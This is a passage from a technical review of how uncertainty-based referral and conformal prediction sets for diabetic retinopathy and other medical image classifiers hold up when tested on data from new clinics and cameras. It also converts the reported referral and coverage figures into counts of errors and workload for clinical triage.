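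On the Finnish images, entropy-based referral lowered kappa. For the deterministic network trained on EyePACS, kappa fell from 0.675 to 0.476 when half the images were referred. Dataset shift cannot fully explain this, because kappa also fell for the deterministic network trained on Finnish images, from 0.810 to 0.709.

To find a better measure, Jaskari and colleagues treated referral as a way of avoiding risk. For an image x, the risk is the loss that the network should expect if its own probabilities are right:

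R(x) = Σ p(y | x) · L(y)

where the sum runs over the grades y. If the loss L is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(y | x), the risk is exactly the predictive entropy. Entropy is therefore the natural measure for someone who wants a low negative log-likelihood, but not necessarily for someone who wants a high kappa.

A single prediction has no kappa, so they start with the table of predictions and labels from the validation set, C, and add one image to it. If Sⱼᵢ stands for one extra image with predicted grade j and true grade i, the new measure is

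R(x) = − Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ · κ(C + Sⱼᵢ)

They call it QWK-Risk. The table shows its effect on the deterministic network's kappa.

| Training data | Test data | No referral | Half referred by entropy | Half referred by QWK-Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | EyePACS | 0.797 | 0.813 | 0.921 |
| EyePACS | Finnish hospital | 0.675 | 0.476 | 0.814 |
| EyePACS | Messidor-2 | 0.807 | 0.917 | 0.919 |
| EyePACS | APTOS | 0.831 | 0.948 | 0.665 |
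| Finnish hospital | Finnish hospital | 0.810 | 0.709 | 0.894 |

The best Bayesian method on the Finnish images was an ensemble using generalised variational inference. It scored 0.899, barely above the deterministic network's 0.894. The choice of uncertainty measure affected the results far more than the choice of network.

Some of the improvement probably comes from the mix of grades that QWK-Risk retains. Suppose the validation set is large and its predicted and true grades have the same average, μ. Expanding the formula to first order then shows that QWK-Risk ranks images by

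κV − (1 − κ)(m − μ)²

where m and V are the mean and variance of the grade under the network's probabilities for that image. The first term refers images whose grade is in doubt. The second retains images whose predicted grade is far from average, which in a mostly healthy population means eyes that look severely diseased. With κ = 0.8 and μ = 0.4:

| Network's probabilities | Entropy | QWK-Risk score |
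|---|---|---|
| Half grade 0, half grade 2 | 0.693 | 0.73 |
| Certain of grade 0 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Half grade 1, half grade 2 | 0.693 | −0.04 |
| Half grade 3, half grade 4 | 0.693 | −1.72 |

A screening programme most needs a second opinion on eyes at the border between mild and moderate disease, but QWK-Risk ranks such an eye slightly below one that the network is certain is healthy.

This ranking raises kappa because kappa depends on a spread of grades. If a network calls 1,000 retained eyes healthy and 980 of them are, its accuracy is 98% but its kappa is zero. In the Finnish test set, 68% of the eyes are healthy, so the half retained using entropy may be nearly all healthy. On APTOS, where 41% of the eyes are referable, QWK-Risk may retain so many diseased eyes that too few healthy ones remain, which also narrows the spread. That would explain why each measure succeeds on the dataset where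 the other fails. A count of the retained errors would test this explanation, but Jaskari and colleagues report only kappa for five grades.

They add that inconsistent grading may distort the results on new datasets. For instance, no standard scale covers treated eyes, so graders may give the same eye different grades.

### Large pretrained models on the RETINA tasks

Plex, the model that Tran and colleagues tested on RETINA, is a large vision transformer pretrained on everyday photographs. It adds an efficient ensemble method and a final layer that models noisy labels. Pretraining did not help on EyePACS, where Plex had an AUC of 0.889 against 0.925 for the ensemble of dropout networks from the original benchmark.

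Plex did better on APTOS, with an AUC of 0.952 against 0.941 for the same ensemble. Its probabilities were also much less overconfident, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.44 against the ensemble's 0.92. RETINA's function-space ensemble had already reached 88.9% accuracy on APTOS, about the same as Plex, although Tran and colleagues describe Plex as beating the best earlier result.

The gains did not extend to referral. Averaged over all referral rates, Plex's accuracy on APTOS was 90.4%, compared with 89.5% for the same transformer without the additions. RETINA's mean-field and rank-1 ensembles had reached 92.4% and 92.8% with much smaller networks. For every pretrained model that Tran and colleagues tested, accuracy on APTOS stopped rising steadily as the referral rate increased. They found no such problem on severe disease, where Plex averaged 96.9%.

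Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, looked for the cause by examining another pretrained transformer's errors on APTOS by type. Missed cases mostly had high entropy, while many false alarms had low entropy. A ResNet-50 with Monte Carlo dropout showed nearly the same pattern. This supports the inference from RETINA's summary scores that the confident errors on APTOS were mainly healthy eyes classed as diseased. Some healthy eyes got a more extreme score for disease than any correctly classified healthy eye got for health.

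They then compared several remedies, scored by the average over the referral curve on APTOS:

| Method | Average AUC | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained transformer | 0.868 | 91.7% |
| With Monte Carlo dropout | 0.870 | 93.0% |
| With contrastive training on unlabelled images | 0.827 | 90.4% |
| With split referral | 0.964 | 94.4% |
| With domain-adversarial training | 0.979 | 96.0% |

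Contrastive training teaches a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same photograph. After contrastive training on images from both EyePACS and APTOS, the network's features separated the two datasets more clearly than they separated diseased from healthy eyes.

Split referral ranks positive and negative predictions separately by uncertainty and refers the same share of each. Confident false positives therefore no longer displace correct negative predictions from the retained set. Part of the gain in AUC follows automatically from retaining both kinds of prediction, so the 2.7-point gain in accuracy is better evidence for the method. Split referral needs no retraining, but a clinic would need a separate uncertainty threshold for each kind of prediction.

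Domain-adversarial training changes the network itself by rewarding correct predictions on labelled EyePACS images and penalising features that reveal which dataset an image came from. Training needs photographs from the new clinic but no grades for them, which makes the approach fairly practical. It also cut the calibration error from 0.104 to 0.039. However, it removes signs of a new camera from the features, so the same network would be poor at detecting the next change of equipment.

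Pretraining on retinal images doesn't remove the problem of ranking errors either. Jebeli and colleagues compared models including RETFound-Green, a foundation model for retinal images. For diabetic retinopathy, the best combination of model and uncertainty method could keep 6.0% of images while making errors on no more than 5% of those kept. In all nine pairings of three diseases with three models, the spread of a deep ensemble's predictions ranked errors worse than ordinary confidence did.

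### Last layers on RETFound

Mardhani's study of last layers on frozen RETFound features has some of the best and worst referral results in this literature. The best come from APTOS, where he trained on 2,930 images and reported results on 366 validation images, 154 of which showed disease.

| Final layer | Checkpoint chosen for | AUC | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not stated | 0.958 | 17 | 27 |
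| Variational | Low validation loss | 0.965 | 18 | 21 |
| Variational | Sensitivity | 0.961 | 6 | 33 |
| Variational | Balanced performance | 0.962 | 7 | 29 |
| Laplace | Low validation loss | 0.967 | 21 | 17 |
| Laplace | Sensitivity | 0.959 | 8 | 30 |
| SNGP | Low validation loss | 0.976 | 18 | 16 |
| SNGP | Sensitivity | 0.971 | 3 | 30 |

The Bayesian layers missed few cases only when Mardhani picked a checkpoint (a saved stage of training) for sensitivity or balanced performance. With checkpoints picked for low loss, they missed 18 to 21 cases, slightly more than the ordinary layer. He reports no ordinary-layer checkpoint picked for sensitivity or balanced performance, so the table cannot show whether Bayesian methods caused the drop in missed cases.

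When the most uncertain 20% of images went to an expert, the sensitivity-selected SNGP layer's missed cases fell from three to none. Zero misses among the 129 diseased eyes that remained is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.3%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the checkpoint names suggest that he selected the checkpoints on these same validation images. He set aside another 366 images for testing but reports no results on them.

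He then used the larger DDR dataset in two experiments. In one, he trained new final layers on DDR, which tests whether the method works on harder data but involves no shift. In the other, he applied the SNGP layer he had trained on APTOS to DDR without retraining it. The table gives results on 1,878 DDR images, 844 of them diseased, with 20% referred by entropy.

| Final layer | AUC | Missed, no referral | Missed after referral | Expected after random referral |
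|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational, trained on DDR | 0.863 | 129 | 72 | 103 |
| SNGP, trained on APTOS | 0.583 | 616 | 519 | 493 |

The layer trained on DDR produced useful uncertainty estimates, though weaker than those on APTOS. The transferred layer barely separated diseased eyes from healthy ones. Ranking by variance instead of entropy left 478 missed cases, slightly better than chance, but caught only 4 of the 137 false alarms.

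Changing the cut-off did not fix the transferred layer's poor performance. At a cut-off of 0.01, the layer still missed 10 diseased eyes and wrongly flagged 1,018 of the 1,034 healthy ones. That was even worse than the ordinary layer trained on DDR, which missed no diseased eyes but raised 928 false alarms.

This small, single-author study used one external dataset and a simplified version of SNGP, so it cannot show that distance-aware methods fail in general. But the transfer failure is too large to be sampling error, and nothing in the APTOS results predicted it.

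### Uncertainty about particular grades

Toure and Stephens' per-grade scores can distinguish errors that have almost the same mutual information. In their pooled retinal data, mutual information averaged 0.024 nats for severe cases misread as healthy and 0.027 for severe cases misread as moderate. Only the first kind of error would give a patient a false all-clear. Different grades contributed most of the uncertainty in each kind of error.

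They also propose a score for disagreement across the referral threshold. For each pair of one non-referable grade i and one referable grade j, it computes

√(Cᵢ · Cⱼ) · max(0, −ρᵢⱼ)

and adds up the results. Here Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the two grades' shares of the mutual information, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between their probabilities across the sampled networks. The score is high when the networks trade probability between a safe grade and a dangerous one.

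The best score depended on how they sampled the networks. They measured the share of retained referable eyes that the network misclassified as non-referable, averaged over all referral rates. With variational inference, this average was 0.285 when they referred by the larger of the two referable grades' shares and 0.416 with the new score. With Monte Carlo dropout, the new score did better, at 0.197 against 0.419. The new score also did better with a five-member ensemble. A developer would therefore have to choose the score using labelled images, and a choice made on pooled data like theirs might not be the best one at a new clinic.

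Looking only at uncertainty about the dangerous class can also make a shift harder to detect. In an experiment on predicting deaths in intensive care, Toure and Stephens trained on one set of patients and tested whether uncertainty picked out newborns. The summed shares reached an AUROC of 0.815, but the share for death alone reached only 0.740, because most of the extra uncertainty concerned survival.

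A model can also use the order of the grades. *Uncertainty-Aware Ordinal Deep Learning for cross-Dataset Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* describes a network that makes four yes-or-no predictions, each for whether the disease exceeds a given grade. For each prediction, it outputs two amounts of "evidence", a for yes and b for no. The probability of yes is (a + 1) / (a + b + 2), and uncertainty is high when a + b is small. This evidential approach needs one pass through the network and no distribution over weights.

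The network reached 87.6% accuracy and a kappa of 0.94, against 82.6% and 0.918 for a version without the evidential part and its accompanying attention module. The study is "cross-dataset" only in that its training data combined APTOS, Messidor-2 and part of EyePACS. It did not test on an unseen dataset or report a referral curve, so it does not show whether the uncertainty estimates remain reliable under dataset shift.

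### Diseases absent from training

Cameras used in retinopathy screening also photograph eyes with other diseases. *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced UIOS, an early system for this problem. UIOS classifies photographs into nine categories, including diabetic retinopathy, and uses an evidential uncertainty score to decide which photographs need a manual check.

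They fixed the threshold in advance, as a clinic would have to, and tested it on three sets of images from the nine categories. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity.

| Test images | Standard network, F1 | UIOS, F1 | UIOS after referral, F1 | Share referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 92.2% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 9.8% |
| Another source | 80.7% | 87.2% | 97.0% | 23.2% |
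| Early or ambiguous disease | 64.7% | 77.2% | 91.9% | 47.6% |

In Wang and colleagues' study, the referral rate rose as the images got harder, as it should with a fixed threshold. On APTOS, the predictions of most RETINA networks had instead become more certain. The two results are hard to compare directly because Wang and colleagues' second source supplied only 435 images, and their task was to distinguish nine conditions rather than judge severity.

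UIOS also flagged 82% to 87% of photographs showing diseases outside its nine categories, and 89% of low-quality photographs. It accepted the other 13% to 18% of photographs of unfamiliar diseases, and those diagnoses had to be wrong because the correct disease was not among its categories. Simple entropy did slightly better than UIOS on one of the two collections of unfamiliar diseases.

In *Uncertainty Analysis of Deep Kernel Learning Methods on Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, Siebert, Grasshoff and Rostalski (2023) addressed the same risk by putting a Gaussian process layer on top of an image network. They found that this model detected other eye diseases better than common approximate Bayesian networks did.

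### A check on thyroid ultrasound

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ultrasound images in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*. They trained five networks on TN5000, a collection of 5,000 images, to recognise malignant nodules. The system sent an image to a radiologist if the networks disagreed or if their average probability of malignancy was intermediate, and otherwise recommended for or against a biopsy. They then applied the system to 614 images from another dataset, TN3K, without changing any settings.

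| | TN5000 | TN3K |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.938 | 0.787 |
| Calibration error | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Images sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Biopsy recommendations that were correct | 95.1% | 62.4% |

These figures use the same policy on both datasets. Sadib and colleagues had chosen a stricter policy beforehand for the external test. It sent 83.7% of the TN3K images to a radiologist, and 76.6% of its biopsy recommendations were correct.

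The system withheld recommendations more often on the new images, but those it did make were much less reliable. The lower share of malignant nodules in TN3K explains part of the drop. With that share and the error rates from TN5000, about 83% of recommendations would have been correct, but only 62.4% were. The system recommended a biopsy for 22% of benign nodules in TN3K, about twice the rate in TN5000. It never recommended against biopsy for a malignant nodule, but it advised against biopsy for only six images in total.

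As on APTOS, most of the remaining errors were false alarms. Disagreement between the networks also predicted errors less well than ordinary confidence did, even on TN5000. Srivastava and colleagues found that referral also failed on chest X-rays from a new source, and that split referral and domain-adversarial training again helped.

### Where referral still helped

| Training data | Test data | Method | Did referral still help? |
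|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | Finnish hospital, two classes | Deterministic and nine Bayesian methods, entropy | Yes, AUC rose for all ten |
| EyePACS | Finnish hospital, five grades | The same ten, entropy | No, kappa fell for all ten |
| EyePACS | Finnish hospital, five grades | The same ten, QWK-Risk | Kappa rose for all ten, perhaps partly through the mix of grades |
| EyePACS | Messidor-2, two classes | The same ten, entropy | Yes, AUC rose for all ten |
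| EyePACS | APTOS, two classes | The same ten, entropy | No by AUC; errors not reported |
| EyePACS | APTOS, two classes | Plex and other large pretrained models | A little, but accuracy did not rise steadily |
| EyePACS, grades 0–2 | EyePACS, grades 3–4 | Plex | Yes |
| EyePACS | APTOS, two classes | Pretrained transformer with split referral | Yes |
| EyePACS and unlabelled APTOS | APTOS, two classes | Domain-adversarial transformer | Yes |
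| APTOS | APTOS | SNGP layer on RETFound | Yes, but on validation images without shift |
| DDR | DDR | Variational layer on RETFound | Yes, without shift |
| APTOS | DDR | SNGP layer on RETFound | No, worse than chance for missed disease |
| EyePACS, APTOS and Messidor-2 | The same three | Variational network, per-grade scores | Yes, without shift |
| EyePACS, APTOS and Messidor-2 | The same three | Evidential ordinal network | Not tested |
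| Nine retinal conditions | Same conditions, another source | UIOS | Yes, with 23% referred |
| TN5000 (thyroid) | TN3K (thyroid) | Five-network ensemble | Partly: more referrals, but unreliable biopsy recommendations |

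## Prediction sets with coverage guarantees

The uncertainty scores in these experiments rank images without guaranteeing an error rate. Conformal prediction, the main non-Bayesian alternative, turns a network's output into a set of possible grades, such as "moderate or severe", and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct grade. This guarantee holds for any network, even an inaccurate one, but only while new patients resemble those used to set up the method.

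### How to build a prediction set

Most studies use split conformal prediction, which works on a network that has finished training. The developer sets aside n graded photographs that played no part in the training, called the calibration set. A nonconformity score s(x, y) measures how badly grade y fits photograph x. The simplest one, LAC, is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to that grade. The developer scores each calibration photograph with its correct grade, sorts the scores from low to high, and takes as the threshold q the score in position

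⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the accepted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. The prediction set for a new photograph contains every grade that passes:

C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≤ q }

With 19 calibration photographs and a coverage target of 90%, the threshold is the 18th lowest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.85, the prediction set includes every grade to which the network assigns a probability of at least 0.15.

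| Photograph | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | {0} |
| B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 | {1, 2, 3} |
| C | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | {1, 3} |

The set for photograph C skips grade 2, which makes little sense on an ordered scale.

C(x) contains the correct grade with probability at least 1 − α. Researchers call this probability coverage, but work on referral uses the same word for the share of images retained. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) proves this guarantee for images drawn independently from one source. It notes that a weaker condition is enough, exchangeability, which means that every order in which the images might have arrived is equally likely. The new photograph's score is then equally likely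 to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 18.

That argument doesn't require the network to be accurate. A useless network still reaches 90% coverage by returning nearly every grade for nearly every eye, so coverage means little unless we also know how large the sets are.

### An average over all patients

If prediction sets for 1,000 EyePACS test images covered only 30% of the 46 with severe or proliferative disease and 93% of the rest, overall coverage would still be 90%.

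Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found that prediction sets for photographs of seven skin conditions met their overall coverage target only because they covered ordinary moles more often than the target required. Coverage fell short for every other class, including melanoma.

A developer can guarantee coverage for each grade by calibrating each one separately, but this requires enough images of the rarest grade. A calibration set of 366 APTOS images would include about 19 severe (grade 3) cases. At a 95% target, the threshold for 19 images is their highest score. With 18 images, no finite threshold would satisfy the formula, and every prediction set would have to include grade 3.

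Separate thresholds for each class do not guarantee coverage on images from a new device either. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* calibrated each class of skin lesion separately, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was 90.4% on images from the original source and 84.2% on images from another device, even though the average prediction set grew from 1.56 classes to 1.89.

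### From APTOS to IDRiD and Messidor-2

Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) ran the most direct test on retinopathy in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*. They trained networks on 2,930 APTOS images, calibrated on 366 others and tested on another 366. They then applied the same thresholds to 455 IDRiD images, 84 of them severe.

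They compared three standard scores with one designed for ordered grades. Adaptive prediction sets (APS), the best of the standard scores, adds up the grades' probabilities from the most likely grade down to the one being scored. The ordinal score starts from the most likely grade and repeatedly adds the more probable neighbouring grade, so its sets always contain consecutive grades. The figures are averages over five training runs.

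| Network | Target | Sets | Coverage, APTOS | Coverage, IDRiD | Coverage of severe eyes, IDRiD | Grades per set, IDRiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 90% | APS | 92.8% | 71.0% | 43.1% | 1.65 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 90% | Intervals | 94.0% | 76.6% | 71.0% | 1.87 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95% | APS | 96.2% | 82.7% | 63.6% | 2.17 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95% | Intervals | 96.5% | 85.5% | 86.0% | 2.32 |
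| ResNet-50 | 90% | APS | 95.4% | 81.4% | 63.6% | 2.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 90% | Intervals | 95.8% | 85.8% | 88.3% | 2.47 |
| ResNet-50 | 95% | APS | 97.8% | 90.7% | 75.0% | 2.89 |
| ResNet-50 | 95% | Intervals | 97.4% | 93.9% | 94.5% | 3.03 |

Every combination in the table met its coverage target on APTOS and missed it on IDRiD. With APS, coverage fell most for severe disease, which makes up 18% of IDRiD but 5% of the APTOS training images. The prediction sets were larger on IDRiD, but not by enough to meet the targets.

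Calibration error did not reveal the poor coverage. For a third network, a vision transformer, calibration error fell from 0.150 on APTOS to 0.076 on IDRiD, but the network's APS sets covered only 41.6% of the severe IDRiD eyes at the 90% target.

With ResNet-50 at the 95% target, intervals covered about 79 of the 84 severe eyes, compared with 63 for APS. The samples are small, but the 95% confidence intervals, 88–99% and 64–84%, do not overlap. Larger sets do not fully explain the difference, because ResNet-50's intervals at the 90% target covered more of the severe eyes than its APS sets at the 95% target, even though the intervals were smaller on average.

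Grade 3's position on the scale probably matters more. It lies between moderate and proliferative disease, so any interval that includes both must also include grade 3. Grade 4 is at the end of the scale, so it can't be included in this way. For EfficientNet-B0 at the 90% target, intervals covered 68.8% of proliferative eyes, compared with 70.6% for APS.

This makes the improvement less useful for screening than it looks. The set {2, 4} and the interval from 2 to 4 both indicate a referable eye, so adding grade 3 raises coverage without changing the decision. Hasan and colleagues do not report how often a severe eye gets a set containing only grades 0 and 1, which a screening programme would want to know. They suggest referring a patient when the top of the interval reaches a chosen grade, but have not tested the rule. The sets average about three grades, and any interval of three or more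 grades includes grade 2, so the rule could refer many healthy eyes.

The Messidor-2 results come from a separate experiment with the vision transformer on 1,744 images. Intervals covered 67.6% of images at the 90% target and 74.1% at the 95% target. APS covered slightly less, at 63.2% and 71.4%. The standard deviations between training runs were large, at 13 to 18 percentage points. Only 75 images (about 4%) showed severe disease, which is close to the share in APTOS, so an excess of severe disease cannot explain the drop in coverage. Differences in the cameras, patients or graders are more likely causes.

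Jaskari and colleagues found that referral by entropy worked well on Messidor-2 in a two-class task, using networks trained on EyePACS. The two results are compatible, because a conformal threshold set on the original data fails if the scores rise at the new clinic, even if the images are still ranked correctly for referral.

### Weighting the calibration images

If the new clinic's images differ from the calibration images in a known way, the developer can give more weight to the calibration images that resemble the new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration image by

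w(x) = p_new(x) / p_cal(x)

which is how much more common such an image is at the new clinic. They then take the threshold from the weighted scores. The guarantee returns if the weights are exact, if every kind of image at the new clinic could also have appeared in the calibration set, and if the same image would get the same grade in both places.

A developer can estimate the weights without any new grades by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. Each image's weight is p / (1 − p), where p is the classifier's estimated probability that the image came from the new source. In a test on aircraft-wing noise with five input variables, an artificial shift reduced coverage from 90.2% to 82.2% at a 90% target, and estimated weights raised it to 91.0%.

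Weighting also makes the calibration set effectively smaller. The usual estimate of the effective number of images is (Σw)² / Σw². If 36 of 366 images had a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 1, the set would be worth about 121 equally weighted images.

The weights are much harder to estimate for photographs than for five variables. If the classifier can always tell the two cameras apart, almost all the weight falls on the new photograph, and its prediction set must include all five grades. Medical researchers have mostly tried to make the estimation manageable. *Robust Conformal Volume Estimation in 3D Medical Images* (2024) rejects training the classifier on whole 3D scans because it takes too much computation, and *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (2026) trains it on a network's internal features instead. *COMPASS* (2025), which uses weighting when outlining structures in medical images,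 states that the guarantee is only approximate when the weights are estimated.

A change in the mix of grades calls for different weights. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, weight each calibration image by its grade's share at the new clinic divided by that grade's share at the original one. For a move from APTOS to IDRiD, severe images would get a weight of about 3.5 and healthy ones about 0.6. Ungraded photographs from the new clinic are enough to estimate its shares, but the method assumes that severe eyes look the same at both clinics. This assumption fails for IDRiD because its images also come from a different camera.

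Setting a separate threshold for each class is another way to guard against a change in the mix of classes. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023), whose tests include chest X-rays, found that on one of its datasets separate thresholds roughly met the error target but gave larger prediction sets than weighting did.

### Recalibrating on local images

The simplest way to restore coverage at a new clinic is to grade some of its photographs and recalculate the threshold. This accounts for changes in cameras, patients and grading habits together, and assumes only that future patients at the clinic will resemble those in the local sample. Mehrtens and colleagues tested it on CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue images from five medical centres. Sets calibrated at three centres lost their coverage at the other two, and recalibration on 1,000 images from those two restored it. *High performance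 white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports that recalibration on 1,000 images from a new source gave 90.2% coverage at a 90% target and 94.6% at a 95% target.

The theorem's probability is also an average over all the calibration sets that a clinic might have drawn, but a clinic uses only one. The smaller that set is, the greater the risk that coverage falls well below the target. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured this effect on images of bowel tissue. At a 90% target, 19% of calibration sets with 10 images gave less than 85% coverage. The problem disappeared with 200 images. If 5% of patients have severe retinopathy, a clinic would need to grade roughly 4,000 photographs to find 200 such cases and have similar confidence about that group alone.

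If a clinic with few graded images uses the same ones to adjust the network and then to calibrate it, exchangeability no longer holds. The network fits those images better than it will fit new ones, so the threshold comes out too low. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction*, showed that this reduces coverage on nine medical tasks, including retinopathy grading on Messidor. Their alternative adjusts the network on the calibration and test images together, without matching individual images to their grades. With about 16 graded images per class and a 90% target, it reduced the average set from 4.00 classes to 3.30 and kept coverage at about 90%. This method requires the clinic to collect a batch of new photographs before it can process any of them.

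Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025), in *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, avoid the need for a batch by refitting the final layer for each new photograph, once for each possible grade. One of these fits uses the correct grade, and in that fit the new photograph has the same influence as the others, so the coverage guarantee still holds. Their prediction sets were up to 27% smaller than those from ordinary split conformal prediction.

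### Compared with Bayesian uncertainty

Bayesian methods aim to give the right probability for each individual photograph. They would do so if the model and prior were correct and the posterior exact, but no retinal network meets these conditions. They require no data from a new clinic, but without graded local images nobody can tell whether the estimates still work there. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average across photographs, but the guarantee holds for any network once the clinic has supplied enough graded photographs.

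The coverage guarantee also doesn't determine how many errors remain among the cases left to the software, which is the main question in referral. Mehrtens and colleagues give an example with two classes and 90% coverage. The sets might be 80% correct single answers, 10% wrong single answers and 10% containing both classes. Or they might be 90% containing both classes and 10% wrong single answers, in which case every single answer is wrong.

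With two classes, LAC does not change the order in which images are referred. When its threshold q is above 0.5, the images whose sets contain both classes are the ones that referral by entropy would pick at some threshold. For referral, Mehrtens and colleagues instead recommend using calibration images to find a confidence level above which accuracy meets a chosen target with high probability. This procedure gives the guarantee that referral needs, but it also depends on exchangeability. On CAMELYON17, it could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000.

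The two approaches can be combined, because a conformal score can use probabilities averaged over dropout passes or an ensemble. Jebeli and colleagues did this for diabetic retinopathy and got coverage of 89% to 92% at a 90% target, whether the probabilities came from a single pass, dropout or an ensemble. They calibrated on a random fifth of the test pool, so there was no shift between calibration and testing. The theorem predicts similar coverage for any set of probabilities. If Bayesian averaging makes the probabilities more informative, the prediction sets should be smaller at the same coverage, but Jebeli and colleagues did not measure set size.

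## What the evidence means for clinical triage

Percentages on a referral curve are hard to weigh against a clinic's workload, so it helps to turn them into counts. Band and colleagues tested their networks on 42,670 EyePACS photographs. If experts read the most uncertain 70%, the software decides the other 12,801. Monte Carlo dropout classifies 98.1% of those correctly, which leaves

12,801 × (1 − 0.981) ≈ 243 errors.

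Random referral would keep dropout's overall error rate of 9.1% and leave about 1,165. The same sum gives much smaller gains on the Indian photographs:

| Method and images | Left to the software | Errors left | Errors left by random referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, EyePACS | 12,801 | 243 | 1,165 |
| Dropout, APTOS | 879 | 104 | 116 |
| Mean-field ensemble, APTOS | 879 | 53 | 114 |

In both APTOS rows, experts read 2,050 photographs. Compared with choosing those photographs at random, using dropout's uncertainty prevents 12 errors and using the mean-field ensemble's uncertainty prevents 61.

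A clinic might also choose its referral rate from the EyePACS curve, where dropout is 97.4% accurate on the remaining images once half are referred. If the clinic applied that rate to the APTOS photographs, it would expect about 38 errors among the 1,465 left to the software but get about 174.

The counts for severe disease look much better. Of 3,524 photographs at grades 3 and 4, the dropout network misses 479 without referral and about 9 when experts read the more uncertain half. The deterministic network's misses fall from 902 to 120.

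### A threshold carried to another clinic

Dropout gave lower uncertainty estimates for APTOS photographs than for EyePACS ones. An uncertainty threshold set on EyePACS would therefore probably refer a smaller share of APTOS photographs for review, although the clinic would need to review more of them.

A rough estimate of the new referral rate is possible if the uncertainties at the two sites follow bell curves of equal width. If the threshold refers a share r at home and the AUROC for detecting the new images is A, the share referred at the new site is

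Φ( Φ⁻¹(r) + √2 · Φ⁻¹(A) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For dropout, with an AUROC of 0.376, a threshold that refers 20% of EyePACS images would refer about 10% of APTOS images, or 290 photographs instead of 586. For the mean-field ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.524, the share would be about 22%. Real uncertainties do not follow neat bell curves, so these figures are only rough.

Dropout's AUROC for severe cases was 0.349. A threshold that refers half of the ordinary images would refer only about 29% of the severe cases and miss between 9 and 479 of them.

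The same threshold on a disease score can also produce different false-positive rates in different groups of patients. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, ran eight commercial systems on 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. Among patients without referable disease, one system, DRISTi, flagged 25% of those aged 30 to 44 and 66% of those aged 75 or over. A programme with older patients could therefore leave its graders with far more to read, even with the same product at the same setting.

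### What happened in clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) conducted one of the first field studies of these systems, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics and described how social and environmental conditions affected the system's performance and the nurses' work. The products have changed since, but ungradable photographs are still a large part of the problem.

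*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared two products on photographs taken without pupil-dilating drops at a German diabetes centre. Of 1,716 patients, 133 had no usable set of images for one product, IDx-DR, and it rejected the images of another 438. Its sensitivity was 90% among the patients it could assess and 53% if everyone without a result counts as undetected. In practice those patients would go to an ophthalmologist, which adds to the workload. IDx-DR would have sent 900 patients for an examination, 571 of them only because it had produced no result.

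Other products have the opposite fault and grade almost anything. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026), software used by staff at ten Danish general practices flagged none of their photographs as poor, whereas human checkers judged 68 (18.6%) ungradable. That figure is on the high side, because an image counted as ungradable if either of the two checkers objected, and they disagreed on about 11% of images. The London figures imply that, of roughly 5,600 visits that human graders found ungradable, different systems flagged between 36% and 96% and would have given the rest an all-clear.

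Referral load varied just as much. The London data contained 24,479 visits with referable disease, 1,978 of them with proliferative retinopathy. The counts below of missed cases are calculated from the reported sensitivities.

| System | Visits flagged for a human grader | Referable cases missed | Proliferative cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | 45,860 (23%) | about 3,870 | about 63 |
| EyeArt | 97,671 (48%) | about 440 | about 12 |
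| NEC | 147,957 (73%) | about 320 | about 10 |

EyeArt flagged about 52,000 more visits than MONA and missed about 3,400 fewer cases. NEC flagged another 50,000 visits beyond EyeArt's total but missed only about 120 fewer cases than EyeArt. Most of the missed cases were mild retinopathy with signs of disease at the centre of the retina. The 0-to-4 scale used in the Bayesian experiments does not record those central signs.

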